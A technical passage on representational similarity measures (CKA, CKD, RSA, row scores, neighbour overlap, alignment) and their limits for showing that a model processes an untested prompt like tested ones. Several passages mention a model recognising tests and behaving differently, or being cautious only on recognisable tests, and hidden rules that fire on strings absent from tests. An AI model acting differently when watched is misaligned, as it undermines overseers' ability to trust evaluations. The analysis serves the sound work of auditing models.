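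In CCA, an input is influential if it is the only one in the set that activates some direction. Its leverage is then close to 1, and it alone determines whether the other system has a matching direction. An example would be a prompt that triggers a mechanism no other tested prompt uses. A complete mismatch on that input would lower the average squared coefficient by about 0.02 with 50 dimensions and about 0.001 with 1,000.

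## From a sample of tested inputs to an input outside it

An input's weight shows how much that input can move the score, but the developer's new prompt has no weight because it is not in the set. To draw conclusions about the new prompt from the tested ones, the developer has to treat the tested prompts as a sample from a larger population.

### CKA as a property of an input distribution

Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, defined CKA both for a finite sample and for the distribution behind the sample. The second definition replaces the sums over tested inputs with averages over random pairs of inputs. Let $u$ and $u'$ be two independent random inputs from a distribution $P$. Let $\bar k(u,u')$ be the dot product of the first system's activations on them, after subtracting that system's average over $P$, and let $\bar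 h(u,u')$ be the same for the second system. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}_P=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\bar k(u,u')\,\bar h(u,u')\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\bar k(u,u')^2\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\bar h(u,u')^2\big]}}.$$

Cortes and colleagues wanted to choose kernels for learning algorithms whose training and test data come from the same distribution. They proved that, with high probability, CKA on $m$ random inputs is within a margin of order $1/\sqrt m$ of its value over the whole distribution, so using a hundred times as many inputs shrinks the margin tenfold. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* reports that 10,000 varied images are enough to estimate linear CKA accurately for a dataset the size of ImageNet.

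The population value of CKA depends on $P$ as well as on the two systems. Systems A and B from the four-input example agree on inputs 1 and 4 and swap inputs 2 and 3. If users send the four inputs with unequal frequency, the CKA between A and B changes even though both systems stay the same.

| Probability of input 1, and of input 4 | Probability of input 2, and of input 3 | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
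| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0 |

Even if we knew the population CKA exactly, we could not tell from it whether two systems process a particular prompt similarly. If a prompt has a probability of one in a billion, the systems can place it in unrelated positions and the population CKA will ordinarily fall by only about two in a billion.

### Two networks that agree on every tested input

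Suppose the tested inputs are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3, and each of two systems has one unit. The first system's activation is $f(x)=x$. The second system's is

$$g(x)=x+100\,\big[r(4x-5)-2\,r(4x-6)+r(4x-7)\big],$$

where $r(z)=\max(z,0)$ is the ReLU function. The expression in brackets is 0 at all four tested inputs, so both systems give 0, 1, 2 and 3. At $x=1.5$ it is 1, so the first system gives 1.5 and the second gives 101.5.

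CKA, RSA and CCA are all exactly 1 on the tested set, and so is every row score. They would also be 1 if the second system were an exact copy of the first. Both cases produce the same pair of activation matrices, so no calculation on those matrices can distinguish between them. This applies to any corrected or reweighted index, and to any measure computed separately for each tested input.

Three extra ReLU units produced the difference, and similar additions work for any finite list of distinct inputs. The counterpart in a language model would be a rule that applies only when a prompt contains a string absent from every tested prompt. Training may rarely produce such rules, but the developer has to support that premise with evidence other than the score.

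### What smoothness and random sampling add

A smoothness assumption would rule out the second system. Suppose neither system's activations change by more than $L$ for each unit of distance between inputs. If the two systems agree exactly on a tested input at distance $r$ from the new one, their activations on the new input differ by at most $2Lr$. With $L=1$, the systems above could differ by at most 1 at $x=1.5$, so a difference of 100 would be impossible.

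This premise gives a guarantee about an individual input, but the tests cannot establish that the premise holds. The second system's activations rise by exactly 1 from each tested input to the next, so a developer who estimated $L$ from the tests would get 1. The true maximum slope is 401, and it occurs between two tested inputs.

The guarantee also needs a tested input nearby. Suppose inputs fill a cube with sides of length 1, and the developer wants a tested input within 0.1 of every possible input along each coordinate. This requires 5 tested inputs in one dimension and $5^{20}$, or about 95 trillion, in 20 dimensions. For text, even choosing a suitable distance is hard, because adding the word "not" to a request changes few characters but can reverse its meaning.

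If the developer could defend a value of $L$, they would not need a similarity index, because the same premise implies that one system's activations on the new input lie within $Lr$ of its activations on the nearby tested input. This bound compares the two inputs within one system, which is closer to the developer's claim than a comparison of two systems.

If the tested prompts are a random sample of the prompts users will send, the developer can estimate averages and proportions over those prompts, but the sample may still miss rare cases altogether. If a model processes a fraction $p$ of inputs differently, the probability that $n$ random tests include none of them is $(1-p)^n$.

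| Share of inputs processed differently | Probability that 10,000 random tests include none |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00005 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.90 |

If 1 in 10,000 inputs were processed differently, the developer would need about 30,000 random tests for a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If users sent a million prompts a day, about 100 would be such inputs.

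Such an input may go unnoticed even if the tested sample includes it. One displaced input among 10,000 lowers CKA by about 0.0002 when all inputs count equally, so the table is useful only to a developer who examines every tested input separately and can recognise unusual processing. If that developer examines 10,000 random prompts and finds none that are processed unusually, they can conclude with 95 percent confidence that such prompts occur at a rate below about 3 in 10,000.

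This limit applies to a random user prompt. A prompt in an unusual language or format may belong to a group with a much higher rate, even if the overall rate is low. Developers usually write or select their test prompts, which makes the sample less like users' prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that a model may recognise tests and behave differently in them. If it does, adding more recognisable tests doesn't bring the sample closer to ordinary use.

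### Why the average is easier to estimate than a single response

*Centered Kernel Distance* studies how quickly an average over pairs of inputs becomes accurate as the sample grows. The distance in its title, CKD, uses the same centered kernels as CKA but measures the size of their difference:

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2=\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar k(u,u')-\bar h(u,u'))^2\big].$$

CKD is 0 when the two kernels are the same. Unlike CKA, it depends on the scale of the activations. If we rescale both systems so that $\mathbb{E}[\bar k^2]=\mathbb{E}[\bar h^2]=1$, then $\mathrm{CKD}^2=2-2\,\mathrm{CKA}$, so a CKA of 0.97 corresponds to a squared CKD of 0.06.

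The paper treats the units, like the inputs, as a random sample, because a brain recording covers only a small fraction of the neurons in a region. The sample has $M$ inputs, $N_X$ units from one system and $N_Y$ from the other. The simplest estimate of CKD averages over all pairs of inputs, including each input paired with itself, and some of its terms also pair a unit with itself. These self-comparisons are too large and bias the estimate. The paper's estimator removes the bias by averaging over every choice of four different inputs and two different units from each system.

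No estimator that uses a fixed number of units can match the true CKA on average for every system. The proof uses a system whose units each follow one response pattern with probability $p$ and an unrelated pattern otherwise. Its true CKA with a system that has only the first pattern is $p/\sqrt{2p^2-2p+1}$. With the number of units fixed, the average value of any estimator is a polynomial in $p$, but the formula for CKA is not, so the two cannot agree for every $p$.

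The main theorem bounds the variance of the CKD estimate. Write $\epsilon=1/M+1/N_X+1/N_Y$. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\widehat{\mathrm{CKD}}^2\big)\le C\,\big(\mathrm{CKD}^2\,\epsilon+\epsilon^2\big).$$

Doubling both the number of inputs and the number of units halves $\epsilon$, so the bound falls by at least half. The number of input dimensions does not appear in the bound. The constant $C$ depends on how extreme the units' responses can be, and it stays fixed for activations between 0 and 1. The proof gives a factor of 65,536 in $C$, which the researchers did not try to reduce, so the theorem is useful for judging how fast the error shrinks but not how large it is.

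The paper recommends estimating the actual error with the bootstrap, which recalculates the distance on random resamples of the inputs and units. The bootstrap is unreliable when CKD is close to zero, as it would be for two nearly identical checkpoints.

Learning how a unit responds at each point of the input space is much harder. The paper quotes the standard rate for this problem, at which the squared error shrinks in proportion to

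$$\left(\frac1M\right)^{2\beta/(2\beta+D)},$$

where $D$ is the number of input dimensions and $\beta$ measures how smooth the response is. With $\beta=1$, the exponent is $2/(2+D)$, and we can calculate how much more data it takes to halve the error.

| Input dimensions | Data needed to halve the squared error of a unit's estimated response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 times as much |
| 20 | 2,048 times as much |
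| 100 | about 2 million billion times as much |

The average is easier to estimate because it doesn't require knowing the response at any particular point. Similarly, a poll of a thousand random voters gives a good estimate of a party's support in a country of any size, but it doesn't show how one voter outside the sample will vote. The developer's claim about the new prompt is like a claim about that voter.

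The researchers checked the rate on random networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 input dimensions, on image networks and on recordings from macaques. For the image networks, the error shrank at a similar rate on ordinary ImageNet test images and on unfamiliar pictures of objects against white backgrounds. So one can estimate the distance about as easily on unfamiliar images as on familiar ones, given a sample of each. But this doesn't show that the distance on familiar images predicts the distance on unfamiliar ones.

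The estimates were less consistent for CKA, whose variance changed with the numbers of inputs and units in very different ways across settings. A developer therefore cannot assume that the CKD theorem also covers CKA.

An accurate index may also be only weakly related to behaviour. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, pairs of models with more similar representations tended to have more similar accuracy on image sets from a single domain, such as flowers or pets. The relationship varied widely on sets that mixed domains and was consistently weak on specialised images such as medical scans.

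### Estimates that are too low

The simplest CKA estimate is too high when a layer has many units and the set has few inputs. It can also be too low. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, studied the version of CKA that already corrects for the number of inputs. If researchers observe only $Q_a$ and $Q_b$ units from two larger populations, the average estimate is approximately

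$$\mathrm{CKA}\times\sqrt{\frac{Q_a}{Q_a+\gamma_a-1}\cdot\frac{Q_b}{Q_b+\gamma_b-1}},$$

where $\gamma_a$ and $\gamma_b$ are the participation ratios of the full populations. If both ratios are 300 and researchers observe 200 units in each system, two populations that match perfectly get a score of about 0.40.

Adding inputs doesn't remove this error and can make the usual, uncorrected estimate worse. *Centered Kernel Distance* describes an extreme case in which each input's activations are unrelated to every other input's. Two systems with this pattern have a true CKA of 1. With 1,000 random units from each system, the uncorrected estimate would be about 0.5 on 1,000 inputs and about 0.1 on 9,000.

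Chun and colleagues showed this problem in recordings from the visual cortex of two monkeys. They split the electrodes in one brain region of one animal into two groups, which should have a CKA of 1 on average. The existing estimates were well below 1 and depended strongly on the number of electrodes. A new estimator that also corrects for the sampling of units was close to 1 even with few electrodes. It still has a small bias because CKA is a ratio, and dividing one unbiased estimate by another does not give an unbiased result.

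When the true CKA is above 0, missing units lower the estimate even with the debiased CKA in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. The debiased CKA is 0 for unrelated random data, however many units there are, but Chun and colleagues explain that this is because it corrects for the number of inputs.

They also used CKA to compare two sets of images within one brain region, which resembles the developer's comparison of tested and new prompts. They made the electrodes the rows and the images the columns, so the matrices are paired by electrode and the images don't need to correspond. In V1, an early visual area, the corrected score was near 1 for every pair of object categories, while the existing estimate was much lower and would lead a reader to conclude wrongly that V1 separates them. A developer could transpose the activation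 matrices in the same way, but each entry of the resulting kernel matrices would sum over all the inputs in a set, so one unusual prompt among thousands would usually change the entries very little.

A developer with full access to a language model can avoid this error by recording every unit in a layer. The error matters if they store only a random subset of the units to save memory.

### What a significance test on an index rejects

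Even if the developer's CKA of 0.97 is statistically significant, the small p-value is evidence only against the test's null hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* presents a significance test that works with any similarity index, and its null hypothesis is that the two systems have no relationship.

The test keeps one activation matrix as it is and shuffles the rows of the other, so that the rows no longer correspond. It then recalculates the index and repeats the process, for example 200 times. The p-value after $K$ shuffles is

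$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one}}{K+1}.$$

With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. The paper also uses the shuffled scores to calibrate the index. A score $s$ must exceed a threshold $\tau$ to be significant at the 5 percent level. The calibrated score is 0 if $s$ is below $\tau$ and $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$ otherwise, so a perfect score stays at 1.

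The calibration is necessary because chance inflates similarity scores in two ways. First, the usual CKA rises with the ratio of units to inputs, so wider models look more alike. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score, which tends to be larger for deeper models because they offer more pairs. To correct for this selection, the test applies each shuffle to all layers of one model and records the highest resulting score.

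The study used the method to test the claim that more capable models converge on a shared representation of the world. It compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with matching text, and measured how strongly each index rose with the language model's capability.

| Index | Correlation with capability before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
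| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Much of the apparent convergence in CKA therefore came from the models' width and depth. Inputs that were close neighbours in one model still tended to be close neighbours in the others, but the distances between them differed. Neighbour overlap also has the advantage that it can be calculated for each input separately.

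Even after calibration, a CKA score can be significant when two systems agree very little. If 10,000 inputs are spread evenly over 50 dimensions, and two systems put 1,000 of them in the same positions and the other 9,000 in unrelated ones, CKA is about 0.015. Shuffling the rows gives scores of about 0.005 that vary by about 0.00014, so the real score would be higher than all the shuffled ones and highly significant.

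For two checkpoints of the same model, rejecting the null hypothesis shows that the checkpoints are related, which the developer already knew.

The test also assumes exchangeability, which means that if the systems were unrelated, every way of matching the rows would be equally likely. According to the paper, inputs that come in groups need shuffles that preserve the groups. In the earlier example that pooled 1,000 tested and 1,000 new inputs, CKA was 0.98 because both systems kept the two sets apart. Shuffling all 2,000 rows together would mix the two sets and bring the score close to 0, so 0.98 would look highly significant. Shuffling only within each set would leave the score at about 0.98, so the test would provide no evidence that the systems agree on anything except which set an input belongs to.

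A developer could instead use CKD to test the null hypothesis that the two systems are the same. *Centered Kernel Distance* suggests a permutation test for this, because the bootstrap has trouble near zero. A significant result would show that the systems' kernels differ over the input distribution. A non-significant result would not show that the systems are the same, since a test on a few thousand prompts can easily miss a difference that affects 1 prompt in 10,000. To support the claim about the new prompt, the developer would need to reject the hypothesis that the model processes that prompt differently, using a p-value computed from a score for the prompt itself.

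## Scores for a single input derived from the indices

CKA and RSA both summarise a table of similarities or distances between inputs. Several published scores use only the part of the table for one prompt instead of summarising the whole table. Another approach rotates one system's activations to fit the other's and measures the mismatch that remains on each input. All these scores measure how similarly two systems represent a single input, so a developer needs a second system, such as an earlier checkpoint, to use them on a new prompt.

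Kolling and colleagues compare how an input lies relative to other inputs in one system with how it lies relative to them in the other, which is what the row score does. They give two reasons against the most obvious score, the cosine between the two systems' activations for the input. The cosine is undefined if the systems have different numbers of units. And if one system's activations are a rotated copy of the other's, the cosine can be 0 for every input even though the two contain the same information.

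### The row score on image classifiers

Kolling and colleagues introduced the row score in a 2023 preprint as a general tool and tested it mainly on image classifiers. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (Kolling, Speicher and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a way to audit attempts to make models fairer. The image results below come from the preprint.

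The main experiment used pairs of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random initialization. CKA and the row scores compared the two networks' activations on the 10,000 test images, taken just before the final class scores. Over three pairs, CKA and the mean row score both averaged 0.925, but an average of 710 images per pair had a row score below 0.85.

Kolling and colleagues also checked whether the networks disagreed on the labels of low-scoring images. They counted an image as agreed if all six networks predicted the same class, and as disputed otherwise. Disputed images tended to have lower row scores than agreed ones, and so did misclassified images. The preprint's charts scale the two groups separately, so they don't show what share of the low-scoring images were disputed. Suppose 800 images were disputed and half scored below 0.85. Then all six networks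 would agree on 310 of the 710 low-scoring images, and 400 disputed images would have high scores.

Part of this link probably comes from the choice of layer. In the layer just before the class scores, a well-trained classifier tends to gather the images of each class around a common centre. If there are ten classes of equal size, with the centres equally far apart and the images tightly packed around them, an image's row records little more than its position relative to the ten centres, and we can calculate its row score from that position.

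| Where the two networks place an image | Row score |
|---|---|
| Both at the centre of the same class | 1 |
| One at the centre of a class, the other 37% of the way to another class | 0.85 |
| One at the centre of a class, the other halfway to another class | 0.67 |
| At the centres of different classes | −0.11 |

In this model, a low score means that the networks disagree, or nearly disagree, about the class. Differences in how they represent two dogs of the same class barely affect the score. The middle layers of a language model have no such classes, so the result gives little reason to expect row scores from those layers to track disagreement equally well.

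In another experiment, Kolling and colleagues made 10 percent of the test images unlike the training data by blurring them, warping them or adding small adversarial changes designed to cause errors. The altered images tended to have lower row scores than the originals, and the pattern held for other datasets, architectures and proportions of altered images. The adversarial result is less surprising because the attack targeted one of the two networks in each pair and reduced its accuracy to about 0. The experiment suggests that two systems often process unfamiliar inputs differently, but they need not. If both networks mistake a blurred dog for a frog in the same way, the image's row score will be high.

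The preprint also compares a layer with a copy of itself with one unit deleted. The deletion subtracts the product of that unit's activations on inputs $i$ and $j$ from entry $K_{ij}$, so an image's score falls most when the unit contributes much of its similarity to other images. Kolling and colleagues used these scores to choose the 50 units, out of 512, most closely tied to each class, and trained a simple classifier on those units alone. With the 50 cat units, it recognised 98 percent of cats, compared with 77 percent for 50 random units. But its accuracy over all classes was 83 percent instead of 93, so part of the gain may have come from labelling too many images as cats. The score describes the layer's own activations, not how later layers would respond if the unit were missing.

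### Before and after an intervention

The fairness study fits the row score's purpose better because it compares the same model before and after a change to find which people the change affected. Kolling and colleagues tested two kinds of fairness constraint on tabular data, such as records of individual people. Group fairness requires similar outcomes for different groups, such as men and women, while individual fairness requires similar treatment for similar people. Group fairness mostly changed the representations of a small subset of people and left the rest nearly unchanged, whereas individual fairness changed nearly everyone's. They also report that the row scores reliably predicted how models trained on the representations would behave.

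The preprint applies the score to GloVe, a set of word vectors, and to three versions that researchers had modified to reduce gender stereotypes. The usual test compares four pairs of words to find which pair differs most along the direction from "she" to "he". In a well-corrected set of vectors, this should be a definitional pair, whose words include gender in their definitions, such as "waiter" and "waitress", rather than a stereotyped pair such as "doctor" and "nurse". The definitional pair differed most 80.2 percent of the time with the original vectors and 97.7 percent of the time with GN-GloVe, one of the modified versions, which looks like a large reduction in stereotyping.

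The row scores suggested another explanation. In all three modified versions, the words that changed most were those whose definitions include gender, which should have stayed the same. To find out how they had changed, Kolling and colleagues measured each word's position along the gender direction. Two of the methods, including GN-GloVe, had mainly strengthened gender in words like "waitress" instead of removing it from words like "nurse". The low row scores identified the affected words but not how they had changed. A developer who found a low score for a new prompt would also need a separate measurement to learn how its processing had changed.

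### Neighbour overlap

Neighbour overlap keeps only the closest part of an input's row. For each system, the developer lists the $k$ inputs nearest to the new prompt, then calculates the share of the first list that also appears in the second:

$$o_i=\frac{|N_k^X(i)\cap N_k^Y(i)|}{k}.$$

If the two lists are unrelated, each neighbour in the first has a probability of $k/(n-1)$ of being in the second, where $n$ is the number of inputs including the prompt. This is also the average overlap expected by chance. With 10,000 inputs, it is 0.001 for 10 neighbours, so an overlap of even 0.3 is far above chance, but it rises to 0.2 for 2,000 neighbours.

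The overlap expected by chance is higher when inputs fall into groups. Suppose the 10,000 inputs form ten groups of 1,000, and both systems keep the groups apart but arrange the members of each group independently. With 10 neighbours, the expected overlap is $10/999$, or about 0.01. With 999 neighbours, both lists contain the entire group, so the overlap is 1 even though the arrangements within the group are unrelated. The same can happen when all a developer's medical prompts lie close together, in which case the overlap at large $k$ shows little more than whether both systems recognise the topic.

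Kolling and colleagues found that images with higher row scores had higher neighbour overlap across three architectures, two distance measures and values of $k$ up to 20 percent of the dataset. The direct cosine between the two networks' activations was not related to neighbour overlap in this way. Each CIFAR-10 class contains a tenth of the test images, so 20 percent is twice the size of a class, and the results for large $k$ again reflect classes more than individual images.

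A few tested prompts with very long activations can dominate the row score, but not neighbour overlap. The trend in neighbour overlap also remained when *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* corrected the indices for chance. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (2025) credits Huh and colleagues (2024) with an extension of CKA that uses mutual nearest neighbours, but this extension also gives one number for a whole set.

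The overlap ignores the order of the neighbours and their distances. If a new prompt lies at distance 1 from its ten nearest neighbours in one system and at distance 100 from the same ten in the other, the overlap is 1. The overlap can also be too sensitive to small changes. If the tenth and eleventh neighbours are almost equally close, a tiny shift can swap them and lower the overlap from 1 to 0.9.

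### Trial-level RSA

*Trial-level Representational Similarity Analysis* proposes a single-input version of RSA. Standard RSA correlates the whole table of similarities between brain responses with a table predicted by a model. The trial-level version correlates the tables row by row, which gives one score for each trial, or presentation of a stimulus to a participant. The paper relates these scores to features of the participant, the stimulus or the task, using a statistical model that accounts for repeated use of the same people and pictures. It reports greater sensitivity than standard RSA.

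The *eLife* reviewers of the original version raised several objections, some of which also apply to neural networks. One objection was that participants saw each stimulus only once, so the researchers couldn't separate the brain's response to a picture from random variation in the measurement. Neural networks have little of this problem because they produce practically the same activations each time they receive the same prompt.

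Another objection was that the method treats the model's table as the true one, so any mismatch counts as weak representation in the brain. A different model could give very different scores for the same trials. A developer who compares a new checkpoint with an old one similarly treats the old one as the standard. A low score shows that the checkpoints disagree about the prompt, but the fault could be in the old one.

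The reviewers also pointed out that the rows are not independent. The distance between trials 3 and 8, for example, appears in both trials' rows. One displaced input therefore changes every row a little, so a developer can't treat 1,000 row correlations as 1,000 separate pieces of evidence. One reviewer noted that this didn't seem to increase false positives in the cases studied, but wanted a justification for the procedure.

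The same reviewer questioned whether the row-by-row and whole-table scores measure the same thing. A correlation within one row ignores that row's average and scale, so each row can be shifted and rescaled separately without changing its score. Suppose an input has distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 to four others in one system and 101, 102, 103 and 104 in the other. The row correlation is 1, although the input is much farther from the others in the second system. The whole-table correlation would change because it compares these distances with those in other rows.

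### The change when one input is left out

A developer can also measure an input's effect on an index by calculating the index with and without that input. This method works for CKA, RSA and CCA. In the small example with systems A, B and C, CKA changes as follows.

| Input left out | CKA, A and B (inputs 2 and 3 swapped) | CKA, A and C (inputs 1 and 2 swapped) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.64 |
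| 1 | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In both comparisons, CKA rises only when we leave out an input that changed places. But the row score for A and C is 0.8 for all four inputs, so it doesn't distinguish the two that changed places from the two that didn't.

With thousands of inputs, leaving one out tells the developer less. Write $a_i$ and $b_i$ for the shares of each kernel matrix's squared entries that lie in row $i$. The weight of the input in CKA is then $w_i=\sqrt{a_ib_i}$. If no input has a large share, leaving out input $i$ changes CKA by approximately

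$$\Delta_i\approx\mathrm{CKA}\,(a_i+b_i)-2w_is_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the row score. When the input has the same share in both systems, this simplifies to $2w_i(\mathrm{CKA}-s_i)$. The change is then just the gap between CKA and the row score, multiplied by twice the input's weight. It contains extra information only when the input's share differs between the systems, as it did for inputs 1 and 2 in A and C.

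The raw change is hard to interpret because it depends on the input's weight. In the earlier case with 100 long inputs and 9,900 ordinary ones, the systems placed the ordinary inputs independently, but leaving out one of them raises CKA by only about 0.000004. A developer who ranked prompts by this change would mostly find prompts with long activations. Dividing the change by the weight removes this problem but leads back to the row score.

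### Aligning the systems first

An input's row score depends on which other inputs are in the evaluation set, so it can fall even when the input hasn't changed. Saha, He and Khosla (2026) criticise this dependence in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*. Adding inputs also means recalculating the kernel matrices. They instead find a rotation between the systems on one set of inputs and keep it fixed while scoring others.

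The method works for any number of models at once:

1. Run all models on the same training inputs. If some layers have fewer units than others, add columns of zeros until the widths match.
2. Average the activation matrices to get a template $M$.
3. For each model, find the rotation or reflection $T$ that brings its activations $X$ as close as possible to the template. If $X^{\top}M=U\Sigma V^{\top}$ is the singular value decomposition, the answer is $T=UV^{\top}$.
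4. Average the rotated matrices to get a new template, and repeat step 3 until the template stops changing.
5. Run the models on new inputs, apply the fixed rotations, and score each input by the average cosine between its activations in every two models.

With two models, the final score is the cosine after alignment, and it doesn't depend on which other new inputs the developer scores. In the earlier example with 10,000 inputs spread over 50 dimensions, suppose two systems place 30 percent of the inputs independently and agree on the rest. An input that both systems place identically then has a row score of only about 0.70. If we fit the rotation on the same 10,000 inputs, the errors from the independently placed inputs largely cancel, and that identically placed input has a cosine of about 0.999.

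Saha and colleagues tested the alignment by retrieval. They took an input's activations in one model and checked whether the nearest activations in another model came from the same input.

| Models or brain regions | Inputs not used for the fit | Correct input ranked first | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 supervised vision models | 5,000 images | 64–87% | 0.02% |
| Language models | 300 sentences | 55–97% | 0.33% |
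| Vision and language models, from caption to image | 200 pairs | 54% | 0.5% |
| Vision and language models, from image to caption | 200 pairs | 41.5% | 0.5% |
| Regions of human visual cortex | Photographs | 12–26% | 1% |

For comparison, CLIP, which learned from matched pictures and captions, scored 52.5 percent from caption to image and 58 percent from image to caption. Each aligned model had learned from pictures or text alone, and the researchers used 800 matched pairs only to fit the rotations.

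These results are far above chance, but successful retrieval doesn't require the activations to match closely. Among the vision models, the average correlation between corresponding coordinates was 0.35 to 0.53. If activations spread over 500 dimensions, the cosine between the activations of two unrelated images is typically within about 0.05 of zero, and the largest of 5,000 such cosines is around 0.16. A cosine of 0.5 between an image and its true partner would therefore nearly always be enough for retrieval, even though most of the image's activations differed.

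Saha and colleagues found that low-scoring ImageNet pictures tended to be cluttered, ambiguous or atypical of their category, while high-scoring ones showed a clear, typical example. Scores also rose with the number of models that gave a picture the same label. In a separate dataset, the scores had no significant relation to how easily people remembered, named or recognised the pictures.

Among six-word sentences, everyday descriptions such as someone sitting in a chair scored high, while technical and biomedical statements, fragments and scraps of web text scored low. The best predictor of the score was the sentence's probability according to language statistics, with a partial correlation of 0.19, which accounts for about 4 percent of the remaining variance. If the same holds for two checkpoints, a biomedical question will tend to score lower than small talk even when nothing is wrong with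 how the model handles it.

The scores depended on more than the properties of the pictures. Largely the same pictures scored low across different groups of trained vision models, such as convolutional networks and transformers, but scores from untrained networks were mostly unrelated to those from trained ones. Scores from human brain regions also correlated little with those from vision models.

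The fixed rotation still depends on the inputs used to fit it. If a developer fits it on English prompts, a Korean prompt may score low because the rotation fits Korean text poorly or because the checkpoints process the prompt differently. Saha and colleagues leave for future work the question of when their alignments hold outside the training domain.

### Directions that the reference set does not cover

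Each of these scores locates a new input relative to a set of reference inputs. If a layer has more units than the set has inputs, the new input's activations can have components in directions where the references have none.

Suppose a layer has three units and the four references have activations (1, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0). Two new inputs, with activations (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 50), both have dot products of 1, −1, 1 and −1 with the references. The references all have 0 in the third unit, so a new input's value there doesn't affect the dot products. A later unit that responds only when the third unit exceeds 10 would respond to the second input and to none of the references.

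In general, we can split the new input's activations $x$ into a part $x_S$ that is some weighted sum of the references and a part $x_\perp$ perpendicular to all of them. For every reference $r_j$,

$$r_j\cdot x=r_j\cdot x_S+r_j\cdot x_\perp=r_j\cdot x_S.$$

A set of 1,000 centered references covers at most 999 dimensions, because centering makes their sum zero. In a layer with 4,096 units, at least 3,097 dimensions are therefore uncovered. If a new input's activations pointed in a random direction, about 76 percent of their squared length would lie in the uncovered dimensions. The share is probably much smaller for ordinary prompts, since a layer's activations tend to vary mostly along a limited number of directions. But the developer is most interested in prompts that trigger a mechanism no tested prompt uses, and these could well have activations in an uncovered direction.

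The scores respond to the uncovered part in different ways.

| Score | Effect of the uncovered part |
|---|---|
| Row score, comparing the new input only with the references | None |
| Row score, including the new input's similarity to itself | Can raise the score towards 1 |
| Neighbour overlap | None |
| Row correlation of squared distances | None |
| Fixed rotation, then cosine | Usually lowers the score, even if the systems agree |

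Kolling and colleagues include each input's similarity to itself in its row of similarities, which explains the second row of the table. This self-similarity equals the squared length of the input's activations. Suppose 1,000 references of length 1 spread evenly over 50 dimensions, and two systems place the covered part of a new input, also of length 1, in unrelated directions. The row score is about 0.05. Now add an uncovered part three times as long in each system, again in unrelated directions. The self-similarity rises from 1 to 10 in both systems, and the row score rises to 0.83. The score improves because both systems place the input far from all the references, although the systems agree on nothing else about it. A developer can avoid this by leaving out the self-similarity.

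The uncovered part adds the same amount, $\lVert x_\perp\rVert^2$, to the squared distance from the new input to every reference, so it doesn't change the order of the neighbours, the neighbour overlap, or the correlation between rows of squared distances. The distances do depend on the length of the uncovered part, so a score that used their actual size could detect it. That score still couldn't detect the direction of that part, which could differ completely between two systems.

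A fixed rotation fails differently. The fitting inputs determine how to rotate only the directions they cover. Any rotation of the remaining directions fits equally well, so the software's choice is arbitrary. Even if one system is an exact rotated copy of the other, the cosine falls to about 0.24 for a new input with 76 percent of its squared length in uncovered directions, because the arbitrary rotation sends that part to an essentially random direction. Saha and colleagues used 800 pairs to align vision and language models, including ones with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Layers in language models of that size usually have several thousand units, so 800 pairs would leave most directions undetermined.

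More references help. Covering all 4,096 dimensions requires at least 4,097, which is feasible for a developer with enough tested prompts. But the row score, like CKA, would still give little weight to directions in which the references hardly vary.

For two checkpoints of one model, a simpler option is to subtract one checkpoint's activations on the new prompt from the other's, since their units usually still correspond after fine-tuning. The difference includes every unit and requires no reference inputs. A large difference may still be harmless, because fine-tuning can change a layer and the weights applied to its output in ways that cancel out.

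### The choice of the second system

How much a high score on a new prompt is worth depends on the other system in the comparison.

| Second system | What a high score on the new prompt suggests |
|---|---|
| Exact copy of the model | Nothing, because a copy always agrees |
| Checkpoint from before fine-tuning | Fine-tuning changed little about where the prompt lies relative to the references |
| Separately trained model | Both models place the prompt similarly, as they often do with ordinary, predictable text |
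| Same layer with one unit deleted | That unit contributes little to the prompt's similarity to the references |

The earlier checkpoint is the most useful comparison for a developer who wants to know which prompts fine-tuning affected. But if the model was cautious only on recognisable tests before fine-tuning, neither checkpoint would be cautious on a user's new prompt, and the row score, neighbour overlap and cosine after alignment could all be close to 1 for that prompt. The developer would need separate evidence that the earlier checkpoint processed the new prompt like the tested prompts before concluding that the fine-tuned model does too.

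## Turning an input-level score into a test, and what a pass shows

A row score of 0.93 for a new prompt is hard to interpret by itself. It is unusually low if nearly every tested prompt scores above 0.97, and ordinary if tested prompts range from 0.85 to 1. A developer can tell which is the case by scoring a sample of tested prompts in the same way and ranking the new prompt among them. This turns the score into a statistical test that the new prompt passes or fails.

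### Choosing the two systems

The row score compares two systems, but the developer's claim is about one model. The developer can compare two layers of that model, or compare the model with a second model they trust.

When the score compares an earlier layer with a later one, it measures how far the layers in between changed the prompt's position relative to the reference set. If they changed it much more than they do for tested prompts, the model probably did something unusual there. This comparison comes closest to testing whether the model processes the prompt like tested inputs, because both layers belong to that model. But a normal score shows only that the layers changed the prompt's relative position by a normal amount, and a different computation could produce the same amount of change.

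With a trusted model, the test checks whether the two models disagree more on the new prompt than on tested prompts. Like the comparison of two checkpoints, it misses any fault that both models share.

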